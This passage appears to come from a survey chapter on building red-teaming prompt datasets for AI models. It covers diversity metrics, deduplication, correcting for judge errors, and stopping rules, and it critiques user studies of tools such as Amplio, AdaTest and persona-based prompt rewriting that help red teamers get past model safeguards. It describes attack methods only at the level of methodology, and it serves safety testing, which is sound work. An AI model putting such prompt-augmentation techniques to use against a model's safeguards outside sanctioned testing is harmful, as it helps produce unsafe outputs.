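Dividing $K$ by the number of texts, $n$, and calculating the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result gives a set of numbers that add up to 1. They play the role of the shares of each idea. In this example they are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which correspond to a group with two of the three titles and a group with one. The Vendi Score is

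$$VS=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

A term with an eigenvalue of 0 counts as 0, so the score here is about 1.89. It would be 2 if the two groups were the same size and 3 if all three titles were unrelated. The score also accounts for partial similarity. Two titles with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and count as about 1.75 titles.

The next table shows how the score of 1.89 changes when someone adds a fourth title.

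| Added title | New Vendi Score |
|---|---|
| A third copy of the repeated title | 1.75 |
| A useful title with a similarity of 0.5 to the single one and 0 to the others | 2.65 |
| A line of nonsense with a similarity of 0 to everything | 2.83 |

The score correctly falls when someone adds a copy, unlike a count of prompts. But adding nonsense raises it more than adding a useful title does, because the similarities it is based on have the same weakness.

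### Reporting diversity and relevance together

Generated prompts have to be both diverse and relevant, and measuring only one of these can give a bad batch a high score. A list of unrelated sentences would get the best diversity score, and ten copies of the parent prompt could get the best relevance score.

Suppose a team wants titles on accessibility and generates two batches of ten. Batch A has nine titles on accessibility, which cover three different subjects, and one unrelated title. Batch B covers ten subjects, but only two of its titles are about accessibility. B covers more subjects in total, ten to A's four, but A covers more relevant subjects, three to B's two. The reviewer also rejects only one title from A, compared with eight from B.

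It is best to report both the share of generated prompts that were relevant and the diversity of the relevant ones. Averaging the two into a single score would hide whether a batch was repetitive or off-topic.

### Removing near-copies and keeping some on purpose

Software can find near-duplicates by calculating $d_{near}$ for every child and flagging those below a threshold. *Intent Laundering* uses similarity thresholds of 0.95 and 0.85, which correspond to distances of 0.05 and 0.15, but these may not suit another embedding model. A team can set its own threshold by sorting pairs of prompts by distance and reading from the closest pair until most pairs are no longer copies.

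The program also has to compare children with one another. Two children of the same parent may both be 0.20 from the nearest existing prompt but only 0.02 from each other. The simplest solution is to process them one at a time, adding each accepted child to the dataset before testing the next.

Human-written prompts also need checking for duplicates. Quaye and colleagues started with 6,105 prompts from a public competition, and removing duplicates cut that by 39%, to 3,748. They then expanded a balanced selection of 1,000 by asking four language models for 20 variants of each prompt for each of seven attack strategies. A program clustered each set of 20 by meaning and kept one variant from each of four clusters. This gives a good spread within each set, but it keeps four variants even if all 20 are much the same. It also doesn't compare variants of different original prompts, so a final check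 for near-duplicates across the whole dataset would still be worthwhile.

Some near-copies are useful. One of the seven strategies changes only the demographic group in a prompt, to see whether the image generator treats groups differently. A duplicate check would probably flag the titles "Card Games for Older Adults" and "Card Games for Younger Adults", but the team needs both to make the comparison. A team can store such prompts as a family, run all of them, and count the family once when it measures coverage.

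### Checking that the gap is filled

To check whether a new prompt fills its gap, reviewers should use the same reference set that was used to find the gap, not the map. If the reference set is a taxonomy, someone who doesn't know the intended category can label the prompt. If it is a set of SAE features, software can recalculate Feature Activation Coverage with the new prompts included.

### Running the prompts on the target model

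The checks so far cover only the text of a prompt, but a red teamer wants to know whether the target model fails on it. Amplio doesn't run the prompts. One participant asked for this feature, and Yeh and colleagues support the request, partly because it could show the strengths and weaknesses of their three generation methods. A red teamer using Amplio can see which method produces better-looking sentences, but not whether interpolation finds more failures than adding concepts.

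Running the prompts also helps the team decide where to search next. If 20 prompts on a new subject all get safe answers, more prompts on that subject are probably less useful than prompts for another gap. If three get unsafe answers, the team can generate variations of those three prompts.

One run per prompt isn't enough, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer with probability $q$, the chance of seeing at least one in $m$ independent runs is

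$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If a prompt draws an unsafe answer 20% of the time, one run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and five runs have a 67% chance. A team that discarded prompts after one safe answer would lose most of those that cause intermittent failures.

Prompts that the target always answers safely can be worth keeping too. The next version of the target may fail on them, especially if a fix for one problem causes another. And if a dataset contains only prompts that have already succeeded against the target, its attack success rate on that target is 100% because of how the prompts were chosen.

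### How well augmented prompts worked on image generators

The 6,105 prompts came from the *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) competition. Participants submitted innocent-looking prompts with the unsafe images those prompts had produced, and described the attack and the harm. Independent annotators then validated the submissions.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *Lexically-Constrained Automated Prompt Augmentation*, used two attack strategies from this dataset to generate new prompts. For inappropriate content, the new prompts caused failures about 72% as often as the human-written ones. If 50 of 100 human-written prompts produced inappropriate images, about 36 of 100 new ones would.

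That is a good result if the augmented prompts take much less effort. However, the new prompts were similar in meaning to the originals by design, so many of the failures may expose weaknesses that people had already found. The failure rate also doesn't measure how many distinct problems the prompts exposed, so 36 failures could all come from the same one.

The larger study in *From Seed to Harvest* produced 27,650 prompts in about 12 hours of computing time. Quaye and colleagues report that the number of places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, but the expanded dataset is also about 28 times as large. Shannon entropy is a better guide because it also reflects how evenly the places occur. It rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. Part of this increase only shows that the language models followed instructions, since one of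 the seven strategies told them to substitute other places.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on three datasets in *Bridging the Scale Gap*. They report that it produced about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage on average, and that the expanded prompts were about as effective as the human-written ones. The 2025 study made a similar claim, but its detailed results show how much it depends on the judge.

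### When automated judges disagree

The 2025 study used three image classifiers as judges. NudeNet looks for exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion's safety filter compares each image with 17 preset sexual concepts. Q16 is supposed to recognise a wider range of inappropriate content, including violence, hate and bias. The table shows the percentage of images each one flagged.

| Source of the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
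|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 41.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Generated from a human-written prompt only | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| Generated from an attack strategy only | 51.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Generated from both (the expanded dataset) | 30.8 | 36.3 | 11.7 |

The expanded dataset's success rate is 75% of the human-written prompts' rate when NudeNet is the judge, 63% with Q16, and 235% with the Stable Diffusion filter. A team using only one judge could have concluded that expansion weakened the prompts or that it made them more than twice as effective, depending on which one it chose. In the third row, NudeNet flagged 51.4% of the images and the Stable Diffusion filter only 1.5%, although both are supposed to detect sexual content.

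The first row also suggests that the judges missed many failures. Competition participants submitted those images because they considered them unsafe. The three percentages add up to about 75, so even if no two classifiers flagged the same image, all three missed about a quarter of the images. Some submissions may have been mistaken, but probably not a quarter of them. The comparison with the first row is also uneven, because people had picked out the original images, while each generator made only one image per new prompt.

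The results for bias are the least convincing. In the expanded dataset, the Stable Diffusion filter flagged 40.7% of the images from prompts about bias, slightly more than the 39.6% for prompts about sexual content. Q16, the only judge of the three meant to cover bias, flagged 6.4%. The Stable Diffusion filter is designed to detect sexual content, so its 40.7% shouldn't count as a success rate for prompts about bias. Some stereotypes are also visible only across several images, as with the Friday service, so a judge that rates one image at a time can't detect them.

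Judges that rate text make different mistakes, but a team can measure any judge's errors by having people label a sample of the answers. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and the judge flags 36 of them (90%) along with 48 of the 960 safe answers (5%). The measured attack success rate is then 8.4%, more than twice the true 4%. If the team keeps only the flagged prompts, over half of them will be prompts that produced safe answers.

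The overall rate can be corrected. With $t$ as the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and $f$ as the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags,

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.084-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.04$$

This works only if $t$ and $f$ are the same for all the prompts compared. A judge may make more mistakes on stories than on direct questions, which would favour a generation method that produces stories. The sample for human review should therefore include answers from every method and risk category. It should also include answers that the judge labelled safe, since reviewing only the flagged ones cannot reveal a missed failure.

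### Growing a test set while revising instructions

Testing also helps while developers are still building an application. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a workflow in which the test set grows as developers revise the instructions in the system prompt. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, some of whom judged new instructions mostly by feel. One said full human review was practical only about once a month.

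Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer questions about finance and politely decline others. The workflow has five steps:

1. A language model reads the chatbot's instructions and writes test questions that are likely to be ambiguous. One is about managing a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses to answer because the question mentions employment, and the user marks this as incorrect.
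2. The user gives a reason, or picks one of two suggestions. Here it is that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even if they mention other parts of life.
3. The language model writes three similar questions. The user labels the chatbot's answers to see whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The language model proposes a change to the instructions, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
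5. The system runs the whole test set with the new instructions and shows the old and new answers side by side. A judge rates the answers, using the user's earlier labels as examples, and the user can overrule it.

In the user study, 16 university students wrote instructions for moderating online comments. They spent up to ten minutes with this system and up to ten with a simpler one. Both came with the same three test comments, but in the simpler one the students had to write any others themselves. With the full system, 51.9% of the test comments exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% with the simpler one. The full system's test sets covered more of the 24 categories (58% vs. 49%), but they were nearly twice as large (14.2 comments on average vs. 7.9), which Lee and Kahng say explains part of the higher coverage.

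The resulting instructions also worked better. Lee and Kahng had each student label 20 real comments that weren't in the test set, then measured how well the model's labels matched theirs. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 with the simpler one.

Testing on separate comments is essential because, once developers have revised a model until it passes a test set, passing no longer shows that the model handles anything else. A red team that shares its prompts with developers should hold back some whole families of similar prompts, because a near-copy of a shared prompt is hardly a new test. The three similar questions in step 3, which form one such family, show whether a failure is general but add little coverage.

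### Keeping records

Amplio lists each generated sentence with the others generated from the same original, the method that produced it and the settings used (the concepts, the second sentence or the written instruction). Users can copy the settings and edit or delete the sentence. A team that reviews and tests its prompts needs a few more fields. The following record is for the title about cardinals, and its review is invented.

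| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parent | "Card-Based Approach to Engage Exploring Ethics in AI for Data Visualization" |
| Method and settings | Concepts: ethics −0.5, cardinals +1 |
| Generated text | "Cardinal Cards: An Engaging Card-Based Method for AI-Driven Statistical Data Exploration" |
| Edits | None |
| Intended gap | Titles on religion |
| Reviewer and date | Reviewer 2, 14 March |
| Decision and reason | Rejected: not about religion |
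| Results on the target model | Not run |

The records should include rejected prompts too, because without them the team can't calculate what share of each method's output was relevant. If reviewers reject most titles made with the concept for cardinals, the team can stop using that concept. For prompts the team runs, the record should include the version of the target model and the judge, and whether each rating came from a person. Lee and Kahng's system uses darker bars for human labels and lighter ones for the judge's.

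The reviewer's name is useful because people disagree about what is unsafe. Quaye and colleagues argue that no single definition of safety can exist, since people's values and experiences differ. If two reviewers disagree, the team should keep both decisions, because an average would hide the disagreement.

### Deciding when to stop

A generator can keep producing prompts indefinitely, so a team needs a rule for stopping. One option is to measure how much coverage each batch adds after review and stop when two batches in a row add less than a set minimum. The invented dataset of conference titles described earlier covered 28 of 40 relevant features. Suppose the team reviews new titles in batches of 20 and sets the minimum gain in coverage at 0.03.

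| Batch | Newly covered features | Coverage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.700 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.900 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.925 | 0 |

The team stops after the fourth batch. Requiring several prompts per feature, as a test set should, would delay stopping.

In Lee and Kahng's simulations, stopping at the first small gain would have ended revision too early. Over eight rounds with simulated users, average accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 in the first round, then to 0.528, 0.554, 0.570, 0.576, 0.583 and 0.591, before slipping to 0.588. With a minimum gain of 0.02, that rule would have ended the process after round 2, just before a gain of 0.026. Waiting for two consecutive small gains would have ended it after round 5, at 0.576, close to the peak. These figures are averages over many simulated sessions and measure accuracy, not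 coverage. Gains in a single real session would be more erratic, which is another reason to wait for two small ones.

Coverage can't measure failures that the reference set doesn't include. For those, a team can sort the unsafe answers by kind of failure and count the kinds that have appeared only once. Dividing that count by the number of unsafe answers gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unsafe answer will be of a new kind. If there are 60 unsafe answers and six kinds have appeared once, the chance is about 10%. The estimate assumes that the team keeps generating prompts in the same way, so it may not hold for a different method.

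Coverage can also stop rising because the generator can't produce the missing prompts. A language model may refuse to write about the remaining subjects, or Vec2Text may garble them. The team should therefore try one batch with another method before stopping. If three features are still missing, someone can write the prompts by hand or record that the dataset doesn't test those features.

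## What user studies show about speed, diversity and relevance

A tool that writes ten prompts in eight seconds may not save a red teamer time, because someone still has to decide what to ask for and read the results. Finding out whether it helps requires watching people use it. Yeh and colleagues did this for Amplio with the 18 red teamers whose remarks appear in the earlier sections.

The participants came through referrals and Apple's internal mailing lists. All were full-time employees with red-teaming experience. Sixteen had done some data augmentation before, and 15 used language models daily or weekly. Their task was to make a random sample of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's RLHF dataset more diverse, so that red teamers could get past a model's safeguards more effectively.

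Each participant joined a video call of about an hour and thought aloud while working:

1. A researcher demonstrated the map on sentences from Wikipedia, so as not to suggest ideas for red-teaming prompts. The participant then explored the red-teaming dataset for about five minutes.
2. The researcher demonstrated one of the three methods, again on Wikipedia sentences, and the participant used it for about eight minutes. They did the same for the other two methods.
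3. The participant filled in a questionnaire and answered open questions, which took about 12 minutes.

The researchers balanced the six possible orders of the three methods across participants. This matters because people get quicker as they learn an interface and may favour the first or last method they try. Since everyone used all three methods on the same dataset, the study is best suited to comparing the methods with one another.

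### How fast people worked

The 18 participants generated 1,218 sentences in 219 rounds, where a round is one press of the "generate" button. That is about 68 sentences per person in 24 minutes, or 2.8 a minute. The number per person varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 24.

The average participant did 12 rounds and spent less than two of the 24 minutes waiting for results, since even the slowest method takes only 8.4 seconds for ten sentences. The rest went on choosing parents and settings, reading the results and talking to the researcher, so a faster language model would have saved little time.

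This table gives the averages per person. The last column divides the sentences by the rounds.

| Method | Sentences | Rounds | Different parents | Sentences per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 21.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Interpolation | 19.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Language model | 26.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 5.6 |

Yeh and colleagues warn against comparing the methods by sentence count, although the language model looks fastest. Users set the batch size with a slider, and some kept the same value throughout. Someone who asks for ten sentences once gets as many as someone who asks for two sentences five times. The number of rounds is less arbitrary but still ambiguous, since a person may do only a few because the method is slow to set up or because the first results were good enough. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the methods in the number of sentences,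 rounds or parents. With only 18 participants and this much variation between them, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The bigger problem is that the study had no session in which participants worked by hand or with an ordinary chatbot, so nobody knows how many prompts they would have written without Amplio. One participant said that their department tracks how long it takes to create each sentence, so Apple may already have had figures for a rough comparison. The same person said that creativity tends to run out after hours of red teaming and expected Amplio to help with that, but the eight-minute sessions were too short to test this.

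### Studies that compared two tools

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest, in which a language model proposes tests and a person keeps the valid ones, with CheckList, an existing tool that helps people write tests from templates. To make the comparison fair, they gave CheckList a matching interface that also showed the target model's scores immediately.

Ten people with a background in machine learning tested two target models, a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2 used for autocomplete. They worked on two topics per model, spending eight minutes on each topic with AdaTest and eight with another tool, in random order. Each task began with four tests that the target model passed. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. They found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one of the 40 comparisons (ten people on four topics each), and the difference was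 one test.

In a second study, 24 people with no technical background looked for acceptable political statements that a content moderation classifier wrongly flagged as toxic. For each of two topics, they first spent five minutes with an interface like that of Dynabench, a platform where people write examples to fool a model. The interface updated the classifier's prediction at every keystroke. They then used AdaTest for ten minutes and found about ten times as many failures per minute.

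Participants in that study always used AdaTest second, so some of the tenfold improvement may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, based on how much people improved with the first tool between their first and second topics. Dividing by that factor leaves a fourfold gain.

These studies measure speed much better than Amplio's does because they count failures and have a comparison. In the study with experts, the researchers also removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. But the results may not carry over to red teaming a current chatbot, because the targets were two classifiers and GPT-2, and most tests were harmless sentences that a language model shouldn't refuse to write.

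Rastogi and colleagues ran a less controlled study of AdaTest++, the version with templates for requests. Six practitioners from a large technology company each used it alone for 30 minutes. Three looked for bias against groups of people in Microsoft's sentiment classifier, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot built on GPT-3.

| Tool | What the researchers counted | Rate per minute | Comparison |
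|---|---|---|---|
| Amplio | All generated sentences | 2.8 | None |
| AdaTest, used by experts | Valid and distinct failures | 0.6–2 | About 5 times CheckList's rate |
| AdaTest++ | Tests that users saved | 1.67 | None |
| AdaTest++ | Saved tests that the target failed | About 0.8 | None |

The range for AdaTest comes from Rastogi and colleagues, who consider their own failure rate comparable. Their participants had a harder task, since AdaTest's users got a specific topic and a set of starting tests. But the study had no second tool for comparison, so it can't show whether the templates made anyone faster.

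People were still learning during the session. They wrote more tests by hand in the first half and used the templates more in the second. Eight minutes per method was therefore probably too short for Amplio's users to become skilled, especially with the concept sliders, whose effects they found hard to predict.

### How many of the prompts were relevant

In the Amplio questionnaire, participants rated each method's sentences for relevance, quality and three kinds of diversity, and rated their overall satisfaction. They generally found the language model's sentences the most relevant and satisfactory.

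People deleted only 3.28 sentences each on average, but they may have kept many irrelevant ones. One participant estimated that "maybe 20 to 50%" of the results from the concept and interpolation methods were relevant. The average participant generated 41 sentences with those two methods, so if the estimate applied to everyone, 21 to 33 of them would have been irrelevant, six to ten times as many as people deleted. Even if everything from the language model was relevant, people would then have produced 1.5 to 2 relevant prompts a minute instead of 2.8.

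One person's estimate is weak evidence, and this participant may have been unlucky, since their interpolation between credit cards and a politician produced two separate questions. The deletions are also weak evidence because participants had so little time to prune. The share of irrelevant prompts could be anywhere from the 5% that people deleted to nearly half.

Participants also knew which method had produced each sentence, and people who like a method may rate its output more generously. Yeh and colleagues could have reduced this risk by showing the 1,218 sentences in random order, without naming the methods, to red teamers who hadn't taken part.

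In Ribeiro and Lundberg's study of political statements, half of the 24 participants described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. Each participant wrote statements for both sides, role-playing the side they disagreed with. Six other people then judged whether they might appropriately post the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements twice as often when the writer belonged to that side.

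A red teamer who writes prompts on behalf of another group may therefore produce many that nobody in the group would send. The red teamer can't easily notice this alone, since the prompts presumably seemed plausible when they wrote them. The same doubt applies to relevance ratings by 18 colleagues if the prompts concern groups that none of them belong to.

Counting failures also requires judgement, because the users of AdaTest++ decided for themselves what counted as one. One user asked the bot for the best band and recorded a failure when it named Radiohead, because the bot had presented an opinion as an answer, though others might disagree. On average, each user marked 6.3 of the bot's answers as "Not sure", compared with 1.6 for the sentiment classifier, where the right answer was usually clearer.

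Participants also didn't save everything they saw. Two who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic ignored the questions it got right. Rastogi and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. About half of the saved tests were failures, but this share partly reflects what people chose to save, so it doesn't measure the target's error rate.

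### Whether the prompts became more diverse

The evidence that Amplio made the dataset more diverse comes from participants' ratings, their comments, and a map of the new sentences. Yeh and colleagues judge from the ratings that the language model was fairly good at varying words, sentence structure and topics, but participants also complained that it repeated the same structure. Both may be true, since the sentences in a batch can differ from the sentence they were generated from and still resemble each other. A questionnaire can't distinguish between these two kinds of variety.

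Amplio already had an embedding for every sentence, so the researchers could have calculated diversity. After removing irrelevant sentences, they could have measured how far each new sentence was from its nearest neighbour, or compared the methods' Vendi Scores on samples of equal size.

It is also unclear how much the participants' work overlapped. Yeh and colleagues report 126 unique parent sentences in total, which is exactly 18 times the average of seven per person. Either no two people used the same parent, or the total adds up everyone's separate count. The second is more likely, because 18 people each picking seven prompts at random from 1,000 would produce seven or eight matches on average, and more if they were drawn to the same unusual dots. The figure isn't good evidence that different people explored different parts of the dataset.

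Some of the gaps that participants filled may also have existed only in the sample. The researchers used 1,000 prompts because most of the practitioners they had interviewed worked with datasets of about that size, and because a participant can't get to know a much larger one in five minutes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues put the full dataset at about 38,000 entries. A subject with 40 prompts in the full dataset would have about one on average in a sample of 1,000, and a 34% chance of having none. A participant who filled that gap would have added to a subject the full dataset already covers. This weakens any claim that the new prompts made Anthropic's dataset more complete, though it doesn't affect the findings about how people use the tool.

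The AdaTest studies have slightly more direct evidence on diversity. In one, a bilingual speaker with no technical background looked for errors of grammatical gender in a system that translates English into Portuguese. The speaker spent part of a 20-minute session writing sentences by hand and part using AdaTest. By hand, they combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all to do with family members and professions, and found four errors. With AdaTest, they found 32, involving 30 subjects and 27 predicates. The result comes from a single person, but anyone can check the count, and it measures variety among the failures rather than among everything generated.

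The AdaTest++ participants created 27 topics of their own, and only two of them overlapped. Rastogi and colleagues take this as a sign of variety, but the six participants were split between two tasks, so each person's topics could realistically match those of only two others. Some of the variety came from personal circumstances. For example, one participant saw a children's maths textbook nearby and began asking the bot arithmetic questions. This is a good reason to have several people test a model, whichever tool they use.

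### Which method people preferred

Fourteen of the 18 participants in the Amplio study ranked the language model as the most useful method, 14 put interpolation second, and ten put concepts last. If everyone ranked all three without ties, only one set of rankings fits these counts:

| Order of preference | People |
|---|---|
| Language model, interpolation, concepts | 10 |
| Language model, concepts, interpolation | 4 |
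| Concepts, interpolation, language model | 4 |

The full rankings cast doubt on Yeh and colleagues' claim that interpolation is the next most useful technique after the language model. Ten people preferred interpolation to concepts, while eight preferred concepts, and nobody chose interpolation as their favourite. Four people chose concepts as their favourite, and all four ranked the language model last. A team that kept only the most popular method would therefore remove the favourite of more than a fifth of these users.

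One participant said concepts and interpolation are more fun and "[help] you think more creatively". Participants ranked the methods by usefulness, and a method can be useful for finding ideas even if most of its sentences need rewriting.

The most popular method was also the one most like an ordinary chatbot, which most participants already used. Amplio adds suggested instructions and a map, but a red teamer could type the same instructions into a chat window, so the rankings can't show how much Amplio improves on a chatbot. To measure that, researchers would have to give some red teamers a plain chat window with the same language model and the same 1,000 prompts, and have people rate the results without knowing which tool produced them.

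Participants gave Amplio 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use and 4.78 for whether they would use it again. These scores are very high, but participants were judging their own employer's tool in a one-to-one call with a project researcher, and people tend to be generous in that situation. Participants also had little to compare Amplio with. Some had no augmentation workflow, and one said that a separate team generated synthetic data for them through a process they couldn't see. The scores are good evidence that the tool is usable and meets a need, but not that it is better than a well-designed alternative.

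Yeh and colleagues also didn't run any of the 1,218 sentences on a target model.

### Writing personas by hand

In their study of PersonaTeaming Playground, Deng and colleagues tested prompts on a target model. The tool is an interactive version of PersonaTeaming in which users write the personas themselves. They describe a persona in any form they like, choose some starting prompts, and get versions rewritten from that persona's point of view. They can then edit these versions by hand or ask for suggestions based on the persona. In an invented example, if the starting prompt is the question about appealing a parking fine and the persona is the nurse on night shifts, the tool might suggest mentioning the hospital's own parking rules.

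Eleven industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI took part. The researchers found them through their own professional networks. All 11 worked through the same three sessions in the same order:

1. For about 10 minutes, they rewrote three starting prompts by hand.
2. For about 10 minutes, they had the tool rewrite prompts using the risk categories and attack styles from *Rainbow Teaming*.
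3. For about 30 minutes, they used the full tool with personas.

An interview of about 10 minutes followed. The researchers logged between 15 and 21 actions per person, averaging 17.2. The most common action was editing a prompt by hand in the persona session (5.8 times on average), followed by rewriting a prompt in the first session (4.5) and writing a persona (3.9). People kept doing much of the work themselves even when the tool could do it for them. Users of AdaTest++ also wrote tests themselves, including 20% of the failing tests for the sentiment classifier and 37% of those for the bot.

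Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona about themselves, usually with hobbies and some personal background. One described a developer working on AI safety who goes rock climbing. When participants wrote about someone else, they focused more on skills and experience. One invented a spy who speaks three languages and once posed as an English teacher. Without being told to, participants largely reproduced the distinction between ordinary users and experts that Deng and colleagues had built into the automated version.

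People writing as themselves were more reluctant than those writing as a persona to make a prompt more harmful. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." Deng and colleagues suggest that third-person personas could protect red teamers from some of the strain of the work, and that a tool could let them switch between writing as themselves and writing as a persona. But prompts written through a persona may be less like those of real users. One participant found that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, which fits Ribeiro and Lundberg's finding about political statements.

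The difference between first and third person comes from observing 11 people as they thought aloud. The researchers didn't assign people to one or the other, so those who preferred to write about fictional characters may also have been more willing to write harmful prompts.

### More edits or more personas

In Deng and colleagues' persona session, people who made more edits to the rewritten prompts had more successful attacks ($r=0.79$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.94), while those who wrote more personas had fewer ($r=-0.68$, from −0.91 to −0.14). One participant wrote four personas, made nine edits and had four successes. Another wrote more personas than anyone else, made three edits and had no successes. The researchers conclude that refining prompts seems more productive than writing more personas.

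The correlations don't establish that this is good advice, though it may be. Each edited prompt is another attempt, so if every attempt had a 30% chance of success, someone with nine edits would average 2.7 successes and someone with three would average 0.9, even if people never got better at editing. A success rate per attempt would be more informative. The two correlations also aren't independent, because everyone had about 30 minutes and writing personas left less time for editing.

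With only 11 people, a single miscounted result can matter. The researchers list one participant with no successes, but elsewhere they describe the same person adapting one of the tool's suggestions and getting an unsafe answer. They may have counted that attack differently, or one of the two statements may be wrong. They also say they reported only the relationship that was robust in their data, which makes it more likely that the published numbers are too high. They treat these results as hypotheses for a larger study.

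### Categories, personas and suggestions

All participants found the persona rewrites more "organic" than those based on categories. Two described them as more natural and conversational. Everyone was surprised by at least some of the prompts generated from their own personas and said they wouldn't have thought of those directions. Several found unrealistic rewrites useful because an implausible prompt could still suggest a plausible one.

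The fixed order makes it hard to know how much of this was due to the personas. By the third session, participants had already practised by hand and seen what the categories and attack styles could do. One wished the categories had been available in the first session, so people evidently learned from them. The persona session was also three times as long as the others. Fatigue, on the other hand, may have hurt participants' performance by then. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects and call for a study that varies the order or gives each group a different method. Amplio's study did vary the order, so its comparison of methods is fairer, although it measured only opinions.

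All 11 participants edited prompts in response to the tool's suggestions for further changes, but often without following them closely. One, for example, saw a suggestion to use a persona's technical knowledge and instead tried a researcher under time pressure. Four went back and changed the persona itself after seeing what the tool produced from it. One participant compared the suggestions to "brainstorming with AI", and several said the suggestions helped most when people were repeating themselves.

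This resembles what Amplio's users said about its suggested instructions, and it affects how to measure such a tool. If a red teamer reads a suggestion, ignores it and writes a better prompt, counting accepted suggestions would treat that as a failure, and counting only the sentences the software wrote would also miss the better prompt. A fair test would compare everything a person had at the end of a session, whoever or whatever wrote it, with what similar people produced without the tool.

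Participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red teamers or supply realistic data ready for production, though two thought it could be a cheap substitute when no people are available. Three said its value depends on whether a team is testing for deliberate attacks or for things that go wrong in everyday use. Many wanted it to infer a persona's goals. A journalist persona, for example, should ask questions that help expose wrongdoing or protect a source, instead of rewording the starting prompt in a journalist's voice. Three participants also wanted to add edge cases from incidents their own teams had recorded, which would base the personas partly on what users have actually done.
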